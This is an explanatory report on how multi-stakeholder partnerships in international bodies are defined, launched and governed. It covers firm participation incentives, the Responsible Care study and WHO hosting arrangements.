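# Multi-stakeholder partnerships in international bodies: how they are launched, why many stall, and how frontier AI developers differ as partners

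## What multi-stakeholder partnerships are and why international bodies use them

A multi-stakeholder partnership is a voluntary, lasting arrangement across borders in which public and private bodies pursue a stated public purpose together. The public side usually consists of governments and international organisations, such as the World Bank or UN agencies. The private side may include companies, foundations, universities, charities or campaign groups. Partners have used the arrangement to buy vaccines for poor countries, write guidelines for large dams and promote handwashing.

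Multi-stakeholder partnerships are fairly new. *Transnational Public-Private Partnerships in International Relations* (Schäferhoff, Campe and Kaan, 2007) cites a count of at least 400, up from 50 in the 1980s. That count left out most of the roughly 300 partnerships that came out of a UN summit in 2002.

### Two definitions

Any count of partnerships depends on the definition used. In the mid-2000s, several studies counted almost 100 in health alone. Another study, which included only partnerships with a company on the decision-making body, found 23.

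Schäferhoff and colleagues reviewed competing definitions of partnerships and chose a broad one, institutionalised interactions across borders between public and private actors that aim to provide public goods. Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, adopt a later version that refers to "collective goods" instead. "Institutionalised" means that the partners deal with each other continuously and under an agreed structure, so a one-off joint event does not count. A collective good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as the end of an epidemic. Because nobody can exclude people who paid nothing, everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, and too little of the good tends to be provided. Writers on partnerships use the term more loosely than economists do. Pattberg and Widerberg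 use it to distinguish public policy objectives from public harms and from purely private gain.

Schäferhoff and colleagues deliberately left success out of the definition. Some earlier authors had called a partnership a "mutually beneficial agreement". That wording excludes partnerships that benefit nobody, so researchers who use it cannot study why those partnerships fail. Schäferhoff and colleagues left out cost sharing for a similar reason, because research should establish whether partners share costs. The UN's official wording does include sharing. In the UN General Assembly's *Towards global partnerships* (2024), a resolution adopted without a vote, partners agree to share risks, responsibilities, resources and benefits, though only "as mutually agreed".

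The political scientist Liliana Andonova offers the other definition in common use. As Andonova, Faul and Piselli restate it in their introduction to a volume on whether partnerships work, a partnership is a voluntary agreement in which public and non-state actors collaborate directly, across jurisdictions, toward shared objectives with an explicit public purpose. They add that the partners must perform an identifiable function through rules, norms or practices, which may be informal. The emphasis is on agreement, since partners join by choice and decide together what they are trying to do. Andonova and her colleagues also state an assumption that most writers leave unspoken, that partners achieve together something none of them would have achieved alone. They treat it as a claim to test, because a partnership may exist only for show, or may be the partners' ordinary business under a new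 name.

### What falls outside

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. For example, companies and conservation groups run projects that support the Convention on Biological Diversity, but the legal obligations rest on governments.

Infrastructure contracts are often called "public-private partnerships", which causes confusion. In a typical build-operate-transfer deal, a company builds a toll road, collects the tolls for some decades and then hands the road to the state. Andonova and colleagues exclude such contracts because the company delivers what the state orders, and the two sides do not work out public objectives together.

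Industry codes and other private standards have no public partner. For example, *Multi-Stakeholder Partnerships Around Delivering Action on the Triple Planetary Crisis*, a 2025 guide from the civil society organisation Stakeholder Forum and the UN Environment Programme, describes the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil as an association of growers, processors, manufacturers, retailers, banks, investors and campaign groups, and lists no governments among them.

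Lastly, a consultation forum brings the relevant parties together without a joint undertaking. For example, each year from 1997 to 2004 the UN Commission on Sustainable Development held a formal two-day dialogue in which governments and outside groups discussed the priorities at the time.

In practice, the term is used less consistently than these distinctions suggest. The guide lists the palm oil roundtable as an example of a partnership. Pattberg and Widerberg name the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry, as one of the partnerships that worked, while Andonova and colleagues place market-based certification among the arrangements that do not directly engage public authority. A success rate for "partnerships" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which arrangements were included in the sample.

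### Five functions

The most useful way to sort partnerships is by what they do. In *Multi-stakeholder partnerships for implementing the 2030 Agenda*, a paper for a UN forum, Beisheim and Simon (2016) distinguish three main types: those that share knowledge, such as the Global Water Partnership; those that set standards, such as the Alliance for Water Stewardship; and those that deliver services, such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Health adds two more types. Financing partnerships collect donors' money and pass it on to national programmes. The best known is the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Product development partnerships combine public or charitable money with the laboratories of firms and universities, usually to produce a drug or vaccine for patients too poor to make it profitable. A large partnership may do several of these things.

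A partnership's function affects who should be admitted. Beisheim and Simon point out that a knowledge partnership may need what they call the "bad guys", since a programme to teach firms about child labour has little point if it admits only firms that employ no children. The UN would want to exclude the same firms from a service partnership. A standard-setting partnership needs all the affected groups to take part in drafting, as well as strong checks on compliance, because a standard that nobody verifies does little for the firms that follow it.

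The UN's role also varies. Its agencies started and drive some partnerships, hold a board seat in others, and only observe in a few. Many relevant partnerships do not involve the UN. Hoxtell (2017), in *Multi-Stakeholder Partnerships and the 2030 Agenda*, stresses that the vast majority of partnerships within the UN are small or local collaborations, although nearly all public argument concerns the large global ones.

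### From Rio to the Sustainable Development Goals

The UN's commitment to multi-stakeholder partnerships dates from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. In Agenda 21, the summit's action plan, governments called for a "Global Partnership for Sustainable Development" and formally recognized nine "Major Groups" outside government. In 1998 the UN created a fund to manage a $1 billion gift from the American media owner Ted Turner, and in 2000 it launched the Global Compact, a set of principles for companies to sign.

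Partnerships became an official product of diplomacy at the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. The organisers divided the results into "Type I" outcomes, which were texts that governments negotiated among themselves, and "Type II" outcomes, which were partnerships that any combination of governments, companies and civil society groups could announce without negotiation. Partners announced more than 200 at the summit. The following year the Commission on Sustainable Development adopted criteria under which partnerships were to complement governments' commitments and were "not intended to substitute for" them (reproduced in Dodds, 2017, *Principles and Guidance Enshrined in Existing UN Decisions on MSPs*).

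A public registry followed in 2004 and eventually grew to 349 entries. According to the UN forum note *Promoting accountability and transparency of multistakeholder partnerships* (2016), partnerships had to adhere to principles that negotiators had drafted in Bali before the summit in order to be listed. In practice, the partnerships reported on themselves. Beisheim and Simon recount that nobody checked the information for accuracy, many partnerships never updated their entries, and the database became steadily less useful.

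The pattern repeated on a larger scale at the next summit, Rio+20, in 2012, where participants launched more than 700 partnerships and voluntary commitments. The total later passed 1,400, and member states asked for a new online registry to list them. In 2015 governments adopted the seventeen Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Goal 17 covers how to achieve the other sixteen, and two of its targets promote partnerships by name. By 2025 the UN's platform listed more than 1,000 initiatives under each goal, many of them under several goals.

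These totals are a poor measure of how much partnering goes on, though they do show how easy it had become to announce something. The newer registries accept almost any voluntary pledge, including one made by a single organisation, and Pattberg and Widerberg note that many entries do not meet their definition.

### Why international bodies launch them

According to the older and more popular account, partnerships fill gaps where governments have failed. Globalisation produces problems that cross borders, states cannot cope with them alone, and treaties are slow or fail, so coalitions of public and private actors step in. In the economic version of this account, given by Andonova and colleagues, a small group of willing parties can agree on terms more easily than the whole UN membership, can tie private incentives to a public purpose, and may persuade others to join through early success.

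Partnerships mostly don't cluster where governance is weakest, as they should if this were the main cause. Schäferhoff and colleagues report a study which found that the Johannesburg partnerships were concentrated where northern donors and international organisations already had interests and capacity. A second study found that partnerships initiated by the German development agency were mainly in developing countries attractive to business. Later data on the UN registry show a similar pattern. Beisheim and Simon cite an analysis in which the large emerging economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China hosted about a third of all partnerships, more than the whole of sub-Saharan Africa. The reasoning is also flawed, because an institution can be useful for a purpose without anyone having created it for that purpose.

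The rival account starts from what the people who set up partnerships want. Officials in international organisations want money first. Public funding for development fell short in the years when partnerships spread, and the UN in particular believed it was in a financial crisis. The UN General Assembly states this motive openly in the 2024 resolution, which encourages UN funds and programmes to engage with companies and foundations "with a view to diversifying potential sources of funding". Officials next want expertise, since agencies face technical questions that their own staff cannot answer and that companies often can.

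Officials also want allies and room to act. In *Governance Entrepreneurs*, Andonova argues that international organisations were central in bringing about the turn to partnerships, in coalition with willing states and non-state actors. On this view, a secretariat that cannot get a mandate from its full membership can still act with the members that agree and with outsiders who bring resources. Hoxtell describes member states' unease over the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a "Partnership Facility", which would have brought in outside money beyond intergovernmental control. He treats such fundraising as separate from partnerships proper, but governments would understandably worry about both.

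The second account fits well with Pattberg and Widerberg's finding that international organisations and state agencies led most of the Johannesburg partnerships. The lead organisation can also shape how a partnership develops. *The World Bank, Bureaucratic Rationality and Partnerships for the Environment* (2020) traces how partnerships with the Bank turned into hierarchies with routine procedures and a fixed division of labour, in which the other partners "listen and comply".

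Most of this evidence comes from one summit and one registry, so it cannot rule out gap-filling in particular cases. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because a gap creates an opening and whether anyone uses it depends on their interests. But the interest-based account better explains where partnerships appear and who runs them. It also implies that an agency seeking funds, allies and visibility may get much of what it wants from the launch alone, whether or not the partnership later does anything about the problem.

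### Blue-washing and the shedding of duties

Critics accuse some companies of "blue-washing", a term that refers to the colour of the UN flag. They say these companies sign up to principles they have no intention of following so that they can benefit from the UN's reputation. The Global Compact has drawn this accusation most often, but the worry extends to partnerships with a narrower purpose. Pattberg and Widerberg report that some of these promoted nuclear energy, biotechnology or PVC and gained recognition at UN level by doing so. Some critics also fear that corporate partners will come to set the priorities of the agencies they fund.

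The other charge is that governments use partnerships to avoid their own obligations. In 2002 the Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the UN, took US negotiating tactics before the Johannesburg summit as proof that Washington saw voluntary partnerships as an alternative to binding commitments. Several developing countries suspected richer ones of using partnerships to shift costs away from official aid. The 2003 criteria included the caveat that partnerships complement government commitments and do not replace them. The General Assembly's 2024 text kept that caveat, which suggests the concern remains.

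Defenders reply that "privatisation" is the wrong word because public bodies lead most partnerships. This is a fair answer to the charge of corporate takeover, at least as far as formal leadership goes. It does not answer the complaint that governments use partnerships to avoid signing stricter agreements, since a ministry can lead a partnership for that very reason. Pattberg and Widerberg, who make the point about leadership, also found that the Johannesburg partnerships had failed to bring previously marginal groups into global governance.

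Hoxtell objects that critics use the disappointing results of the Type II partnerships to judge all partnerships, including the small local ones that some practitioners consider the most innovative and effective. He is right that those results don't support so broad a conclusion, but his evidence for the local partnerships is also weak, because it comes from interviews with people who work on partnerships. Individual cases offer a better argument for partnerships. Beisheim and Simon refer to many case studies in which the researchers judged that partnerships had produced solutions that would not otherwise have come about.

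Defenders can also point to safeguards. The UN restricts the use of its name and emblem, and its agencies screen companies before working with them. But an agency short of money has a reason to approve a company that offers funding. Beisheim and Simon therefore suggest that agencies pool the screening and give it to an impartial UN office or an outside contractor.

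## Why firms join, and how to tell whether a problem suits a partnership

International bodies look to partnerships for money, expertise and allies. A firm needs its own reasons to join, and anyone planning a partnership should be able to name them before inviting the firm. Andonova and Faul, in *The Effectiveness of Partnerships*, list value for the partners as one of the ways a partnership can have an effect. They also note that collaboration tends to be more stable when the groups involved have positive incentives to change what they do.

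### What a firm gains

The most direct gain for a firm is a market. Some products are worth developing only if a buyer has promised to pay for them, which is why donors have committed to buying vaccines.

The second gain is reputation, much of which firms in an industry share. Barnett and King (2008) argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that these firms suffer for each other's mistakes because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. They cite earlier research showing that one company's drug recall cut the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Firms that share a reputation therefore have a reason to care how their competitors behave. In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Nash finds that such codes have emerged only in industries that the public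 and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

Firms also join to influence standards, since a company that helps to draft a standard can steer it towards what its own plants already do. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a US Federal Trade Commission speech, Pitofsky warns that firms can use self-regulation, often out of public sight, to damage rivals they fear they cannot beat in the marketplace. A firm's influence over a standard may therefore harm everyone else.

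A fourth motive is to avoid or delay regulation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a programme in which firms certified as "clean" could put off inspections and possible fines. They add that regulators in Japan and Europe threaten stricter rules to get firms to join voluntary programmes.

Lastly, firms may share a technical or practical problem that none of them can solve alone. For example, the Maritime Anti-Corruption Network has worked to change how governments inspect ships, according to BSR's *How to Prevent Your Sustainability Collaboration from Failing*. A single shipping line would struggle to do that. BSR is paid to design such collaborations, so its praise for the network deserves some caution, but the motive is plausible.

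### A condition for joining

A firm has to weigh these gains against two kinds of cost. It must spend money on compliance, including new equipment, staff time, reporting and audits. It may also lose business to rivals that stay out, avoid those costs and charge less. The cost of complying is roughly the same whatever other firms do, but the competitive loss shrinks as more of them join.

A simple condition puts these together. A firm joins if

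G − C − L(1 − s) ≥ 0

where G is the firm's private gain from joining, C is its cost of complying, L is the loss it would suffer if no rival joined, and s is the share of rivals' business already inside the partnership. If s is 0, the firm bears the whole of L. If s is 1, it has no outside rivals to lose business to.

With invented values of G = 6, C = 4 and L = 5, in millions of dollars a year, the firm joins if 6 − 4 − 5(1 − s) is at least zero. So 5(1 − s) can be at most 2, and s must be at least 0.6.

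| Share of rivals' business inside (s) | Competitive loss, 5(1 − s) | Net result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | +2.0 |

If all the firms are like this one, the situation is stable both when nobody has joined and when everybody has. The first firm to join would lose 3, so nobody goes first. Once everybody has joined, a firm that left would give up a net gain of 2, so nobody leaves. Economists call this a coordination problem.

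So a partnership that covers half the market isn't necessarily halfway to success. In this example, its members are losing money and will start to leave, whereas at 70% coverage outsiders would start to join.

In general, the threshold is 1 − (G − C)/L. If G − C is larger than L, the firm joins even if it is first. If G is smaller than C, it stays out even if every rival has joined.

Real firms differ. A large company with a famous name might have G = 10 and would gain 1 by joining alone. King and Lenox (2000) argue in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would benefit from joining a common programme even if others held back. A convener can start with firms like that. But if they hold only 30% of the market, firms with G = 6 would still lose 1.5 by joining, so they stay out.

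### Getting past the threshold

A minimum-participation clause delays the obligations until enough of the market has signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar clause for states. It could take effect only after ratification by enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Suppose a partnership sets its threshold at 70% of the market. A firm that signs early pays nothing until the threshold is met and gains at least 0.5 afterwards, so signing early is safe. The clause takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if G exceeds C, and it does not stop members from cheating later.

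A subsidy adds to the gain or reduces the cost. In the example, a payment of 3 would be enough to bring in the first firm. A payment of 1 to every member would lower the threshold from 60% to 40%. The payment can be temporary, because the amount needed falls as firms join and reaches zero at 60%. BSR, which reviewed 21 collaborations, recommends seed money from foundations or governments because competing companies avoid being the only funders of something that also helps their peers.

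A legal backstop makes staying out less attractive. Let T be what a new rule would cost a firm that stayed out, and p the chance that the government adopts the rule. Staying out now carries an expected loss of pT instead of zero, so a firm joins if G − C − L(1 − s) ≥ −pT. With T = 6 and p = 0.5, the expected loss is 3 and even the first firm is willing to join. If p is only 0.2, the threshold falls to 36% of the market, so the partnership still has to find its first members.

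The likelihood of legislation affects what firms agree to do as well as how many sign. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* models a regulator and a single polluting firm. The two can always find an agreement that suits both, but how far the firm cuts its pollution depends on how likely legislation is. If legislation is unlikely, they may therefore sign an agreement that requires very little.

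The calculation above assumes that the threatened rule would spare members. Governments often threaten the whole industry instead, and then each firm can hope that others will do enough to prevent the rule. Dawson and Segerson (2008), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses its goal. They find that some firms still have an incentive to take part while others free-ride. The industry as a whole prefers this to the tax, but it reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary, presumably because firms outside the agreement leave some cheap reductions undone.

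### Free-riding and bad company

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. G in the condition therefore has to count only what a firm gains by joining. If half of the 6 is an improvement in the whole industry's reputation, outsiders get that half too, so G is only 3. With C = 4, a member would be better off by 1 if it left, even when every rival is inside. "Everybody joins" is then no longer stable, and a minimum-participation clause cannot make it stable unless one firm's departure would end the arrangement for all. *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements* (Carraro, Brau and Golfetto, 2001) starts from this situation: the benefits of an agreement grow with the number of signatories, and nobody can fully exclude the firms that don't sign.

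Some firms join anyway. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* uses ten years of data from the chemical industry to examine whether firms joined for benefits reserved for members or to sustain a programme that was good for the industry generally. The evidence favoured the second explanation. This doesn't fit the simple condition well, unless members were so affected by the industry's reputation that their own share of the common benefit covered their costs.

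A firm can also free-ride by joining and doing little. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, describe research on the Climate Challenge Program, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the national electric utilities. Some utilities achieved substantial results, while others offered only "symbolic cooperation". Most voluntary agreements had no explicit way to punish such firms, and some had no way to identify them.

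Adverse selection is the related problem of who joins. If membership improves a firm's image and nobody checks its performance, membership is worth most to the firms with the most to hide. After an accident, such a firm can cite its membership as evidence that it took reasonable care. Better firms are then associated with poor performers, and the public learns less and less about a firm from its membership. A knowledge partnership may need poor performers, but even there they are a problem if they join and don't improve.

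### The Responsible Care study

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Responsible Care is an industry code with no public partner, so it is not strictly a partnership, but it is a useful example of how firms behave in a voluntary arrangement.

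Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have certain procedures but not to cut pollution by a set amount. Firms assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel firms, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had not expelled any for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox used a US government register in which plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and together they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size and line of business to identify plants that were dirtier than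 their peers.

Larger firms, firms more focused on chemicals and better-known firms were more likely to be members. King and Lenox measured how well known firms were by asking business students which companies they recognised. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. The researchers found no sign that dirty firms joined in large numbers later or that clean ones left in large numbers.

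Membership did not seem to speed up improvement. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during those years. They therefore advise caution about claims that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not help.

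A comparison with the years before the programme supports the same conclusion. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that outside critics may have turned their attention to the firms that had not joined. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could therefore report a large, real reduction that had nothing to do with membership, so a partnership's own before-and-after figures are weak evidence of its effect.

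The study has limits. Members may have reported their releases more carefully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study also measured only toxic emissions, although the codes covered plant safety and transport too.

Later research found a benefit in one of those other areas, industrial accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that taking part in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, also found a reduction, but of only 0.66. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making firms more likely to join. This may not hold, since pressure from regulators may make a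 firm more careful in general.

One likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an accident costs the firm money and draws public attention, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. Firms therefore had more to gain privately from preventing accidents. The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation, whether or not members cut their emissions faster. Barnett and King found that chemical accidents did more damage to other firms in the industry after a major crisis, and less after the programme began.

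The industry replied to its critics that Responsible Care had changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative says that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. He also points out that the Johannesburg summit had formally recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind.

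From 2005 the programme required all members to be certified by an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect either. An auditor who confirms that a firm has the right procedures may not make it pollute less. King's summary of the research, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), lists impartial checks as one feature of effective programmes, alongside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The certification results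 suggest that impartial checks have little effect without such pressure.

The US nuclear industry shows how pressure from a regulator can help an industry safety body work. King and Lenox cite research that judged the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Fewer companies were involved, regulation had already reduced competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

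### Five questions to ask before launching

The condition and this record suggest five questions. They are a rule of thumb, and the answers are not points to add up.

1. Is there a cheap substitute? If firms can already switch to a safer product or process at modest cost, as refiners could with leaded petrol, both C and L are small. If someone still has to invent the substitute, the first task is to fund research.

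2. Is there a buyer? Customers, governments or donors may be willing to pay for the better product. If nobody is, G has to come from reputation and the fear of regulation, and both tend to fade when public attention moves on.

3. Can outsiders observe the result? King and Lenox could do their study only because US law made plants report their releases, and they say that similar work would be almost impossible in many industries. It is easier to check tonnes of a chemical than the quality of a company's procedures or the safety of an AI model.

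4. Is the set of necessary firms small enough? The number that matters is how many firms it takes to pass the threshold share of the market. Ten firms can negotiate with each other and notice who is cheating. The chemical association needed about 180 members to cover most of its industry's output.

5. Is there a credible rule if the voluntary route fails? A convener should be able to say who would adopt it, by when, and whether it would hit the firms that stayed out. A general warning that governments may act some day is not enough.

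If the answers to the first two questions are both yes, firms will want to take part, so a partnership may need little legal threat. If both are no, G is probably smaller than C, and only a subsidy or a law will bring firms in. A no to the third question is a reason to narrow the goal to something measurable before the launch, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the partnership has stalled. The fourth and fifth questions partly offset each other, because the more firms a partnership needs, the more it depends on a rule behind it.

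### When a treaty or regulation is the better tool

Regulation is the better choice when most firms would lose by taking part even if all their rivals did, because persuasion cannot remove that loss. It is also better when a few firms that stay out could undo everyone else's work. Unlike a partnership, a law can bind those firms and subject them to fines. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties an industry body can impose even on its own members.

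When firms compete across borders, a country that regulates alone puts its own companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. A treaty can address this by restricting trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. However, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to a public good in this way creates, at best, a coordination game, in which countries find it worthwhile to join only if enough others do.

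Governments may be years away from agreeing on rules. In the meantime, a partnership can do useful work by measuring the problem and testing solutions, which makes a later rule easier to write. But it can also give governments a reason to wait, and some firms will have joined for that purpose. Its founders can limit this risk by agreeing at the outset on a date by which governments will review the results and decide whether to legislate.

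## Launching a partnership: partners, goals, legal form and rules for companies

If those five questions favour a partnership, the next steps are to find a convener, work out whose participation is necessary, agree on the problem, write goals, choose a legal form, screen the companies and announce the result, roughly in that order. These steps overlap, and screening should start as soon as there is a list of companies to invite, because it is hard to turn away a firm that has already helped to write the goals.

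### Nine conditions for success

Pattberg and Widerberg reviewed the research on partnerships for sustainable development and discussed their study with large civil society organisations at two meetings in 2014. They grouped the explanations for success and failure into nine conditions, which work reasonably well as a checklist, though founders can settle only some of them at launch.

| Condition | What to do | Can founders settle it at launch? |
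|---|---|---|
| Partner mix | Work out who could bring about the change, and what those bodies value | Mostly, though others may join later |
| Leadership | Find someone to drive the start-up | For the start-up only; later phases need other kinds of leader |
| Goals | Agree on the problem, then on clear and measurable goals | Yes |
| Funding | Avoid relying on one source | For the first few years at most |
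| Management | Hire full-time staff, divide up the roles and agree on how to settle disputes | The structure, yes |
| Monitoring and learning | Report progress regularly and openly | The method and the starting figures, yes |
| Fit with other institutions | Check the goals against international agreements and the work of similar bodies | Yes |
| Political and social context | Study local conditions and build local capacity where it is weak | No, but founders can choose where to work |
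| Structure of the problem | Ask whether a partnership is the right tool | No, but founders can choose a narrower problem |

Pattberg and Widerberg leave open how the conditions interact and whether some matter more for certain types of partnership. A founder therefore can't use the checklist to judge whether strong leadership makes up for weak funding. The list is more useful for spotting missing conditions than for predicting success, and some of the conditions, such as good management, are close to common sense.

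### The convener and the partners

The convener is the person or organisation that brings the partners together, eases their disagreements and keeps the launch moving. Most writers call leadership essential but, as Pattberg and Widerberg point out, say little about what makes it effective. There is not much evidence on how to choose a convener.

Firms' reasons for joining create two requirements for the convener. It has to be acceptable to companies that compete with each other, so it usually can't be one of them. It also has to make any threat of regulation credible, which favours someone with access to ministers. An international organisation often meets both requirements, but it may want money and visibility for itself, so the other partners should ask early on what it expects to get.

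The convener should first map whose participation is necessary. Pattberg and Widerberg advise starting from the change the partnership is meant to achieve and asking which partners could bring it about. A convener who starts from existing contacts will probably end up with the organisations that were already willing. If the goal depends on 60% of an industry's output, the convener should identify the firms that produce it and estimate what each would gain and lose. The map should also include what each firm cares about, its likely objections and where there is room to bargain.

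The civil society groups that Pattberg and Widerberg consulted often raised the problem of unequal power. A multinational can send lawyers and analysts to every meeting, while a small campaign group may have one person to spare. Pattberg and Widerberg recommend open communication and decision-making as a remedy. That helps with trust but doesn't give the small group more staff, so founders may also have to pay for its time.

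### Agreeing on the problem

Partners can all support "fixing the food system" while having different problems in mind. It is better to find this out before the launch. The World Resources Institute's *Success Factors for Transformative Partnerships* recommends choosing the smallest system that the partners could permanently change while still meeting their aims. For food, that might be one country or one part of the supply chain. If the partners draw the boundary too narrowly, they may miss something important outside it, such as trade with a neighbouring country.

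WRI surveyed 41 partnerships connected with a funding programme it hosts. Its researchers rated each partnership's potential, and the partnerships scored themselves on 14 success factors. Of those rated as having high potential, 93% said they had a clear picture of the system they worked in to a great or very great extent, compared with 60% of those with lower potential. This is weak evidence that a clear picture leads to success, because the scores were self-reported and WRI's rating of potential included the strength of each partnership's strategic plan. A partnership with a well-written plan could therefore do well on both measures.

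### Writing a goal that someone can check

A vague goal leaves every partner free to interpret it. For example, a partnership on hygiene might announce:

> The partners will work together to promote handwashing in schools.

One poster in one school would satisfy this. A measurable version, with invented figures, might read:

> By 31 December 2030, at least 80% of state primary schools in the ten poorest districts will have water and soap at a handwashing point on the day of an unannounced visit, up from 35% in 2026. The education ministry will maintain the taps, the companies will supply soap at cost, and a university will make the visits and publish the results every year.

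The second version contains a starting figure, a target, a deadline, a method of checking and a task for each partner. It roughly follows the criteria behind the UN's registration form for partnerships, which Beisheim and Simon list as specific, measurable, achievable, resource-based and with timelines. But soap might have become more common in schools without the partnership, so the university should also visit schools in similar districts where the partnership does not operate. Otherwise the partnership could claim credit for a general improvement, as members of Responsible Care could.

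Precise goals also make it easier to recruit firms. Pattberg and Widerberg cite research which found that such goals reassure companies and governments deciding whether to invest. Chiel Seinen, a participant in such collaborations interviewed in Maes's *Collaboration for Impact* (2018), said he could win approval from the top of his company only with a clear purpose, objective and timeframe.

Goals can arguably be too precise. Beisheim and Simon cite a UN report that found partnerships tend to focus on quick, countable results, which draws money away from long-term investment. For example, it is easier to count bars of soap than to find out whether fewer children fall ill. A sensible compromise is to state the broader purpose as well and agree on a date to check whether the measurable goal still serves it.

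### Three legal forms

A partnership needs a legal form that lets it hire staff, hold money and sign contracts. The main options are a programme inside an international organisation, a hosted partnership with its own board, and an independent foundation. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has long experience with the first two.

WHO sets up networks and alliances to help carry out its own work. According to WHO's *Governance reforms*, a report to its Executive Board, these have no formal governance structure, and WHO largely leads and manages them. A variant is the co-sponsored programme, in which other agencies share the costs or the direction of the work, but the programme remains part of WHO's core activities. Outside partners can contribute but do not get a separate board that controls the plans and the budget.

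A hosted partnership has such a board, but its secretariat is legally part of the host organisation, which employs the staff, signs the contracts and keeps the accounts. An independent foundation is a separate legal body under national law. Gavi and the Global Fund are Swiss foundations.

| | Programme inside the host | Hosted partnership | Independent foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quickest to start; the host's procedures apply throughout | Can use existing offices and systems, but WHO's Executive Board must approve new ones | Slowest to start; can then write its own procedures |
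| Liability | Falls on the host | Falls on the host in law, but WHO can recover its costs from the partnership's assets | Falls on the foundation |
| Privileges, such as tax exemption and immunity from lawsuits | Those of the host | Those of the host | None automatically; it has to negotiate them with governments |
| Staffing | Host's staff and rules | Host's staff and rules; the board helps to choose the director | Its own staff and rules |
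| Control by member states | Direct, through the host's governing bodies | Partial, through approval and review of the hosting, and the host's rules | Only through board seats and funding |

The hosted form gives outside partners a real say, but less independence than they may expect. WHO's staff manual requires WHO to be a standing member of the partnership's board. WHO should not carry out a board decision if it thinks the decision conflicts with WHO's rules or could expose WHO to inappropriate liability. The partnership must coordinate press releases with WHO and keep its website within WHO's domain. Either side can end the arrangement with six months' written notice.

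These terms put most of the financial risk on the partnership. It must keep a reserve for long-term staff costs and pay for any legal claims staff bring over their work for it. If its assets do not cover WHO's losses, the board must agree on how to repay the rest. When the Health Metrics Network, a hosted partnership, closed in May 2013, WHO took on none of its financial liabilities. Founders should therefore include the cost of closing down in the first budget.

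Hosting has also caused friction. WHO hosted eight partnerships when it wrote *Governance reforms*, with 2012–13 budgets ranging from $7 million to $450 million. The partnerships complained that WHO's rules on hiring, contracts and communications were too inflexible. WHO saw a risk of duplicated work and competition for funds, because some partnerships' functions overlapped with its own. It also had no mechanism to prevent countries from receiving conflicting advice from different bodies that they took to be WHO. Some governments took positions on partnership boards that contradicted what they said in WHO's governing bodies. By April 2024, WHO hosted only four partnerships, according to its *Report on hosted partnerships* (2024).

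Some evidence suggests that independence helps. Pattberg and Widerberg cite studies in which partnerships with full-time staff and a formal organisation did better than loose networks with a hosted secretariat. But well-funded partnerships can more easily afford their own staff, so money may explain part of the difference. Pattberg and Widerberg also advise founders to use existing institutions as far as possible, to avoid creating another bureaucracy.

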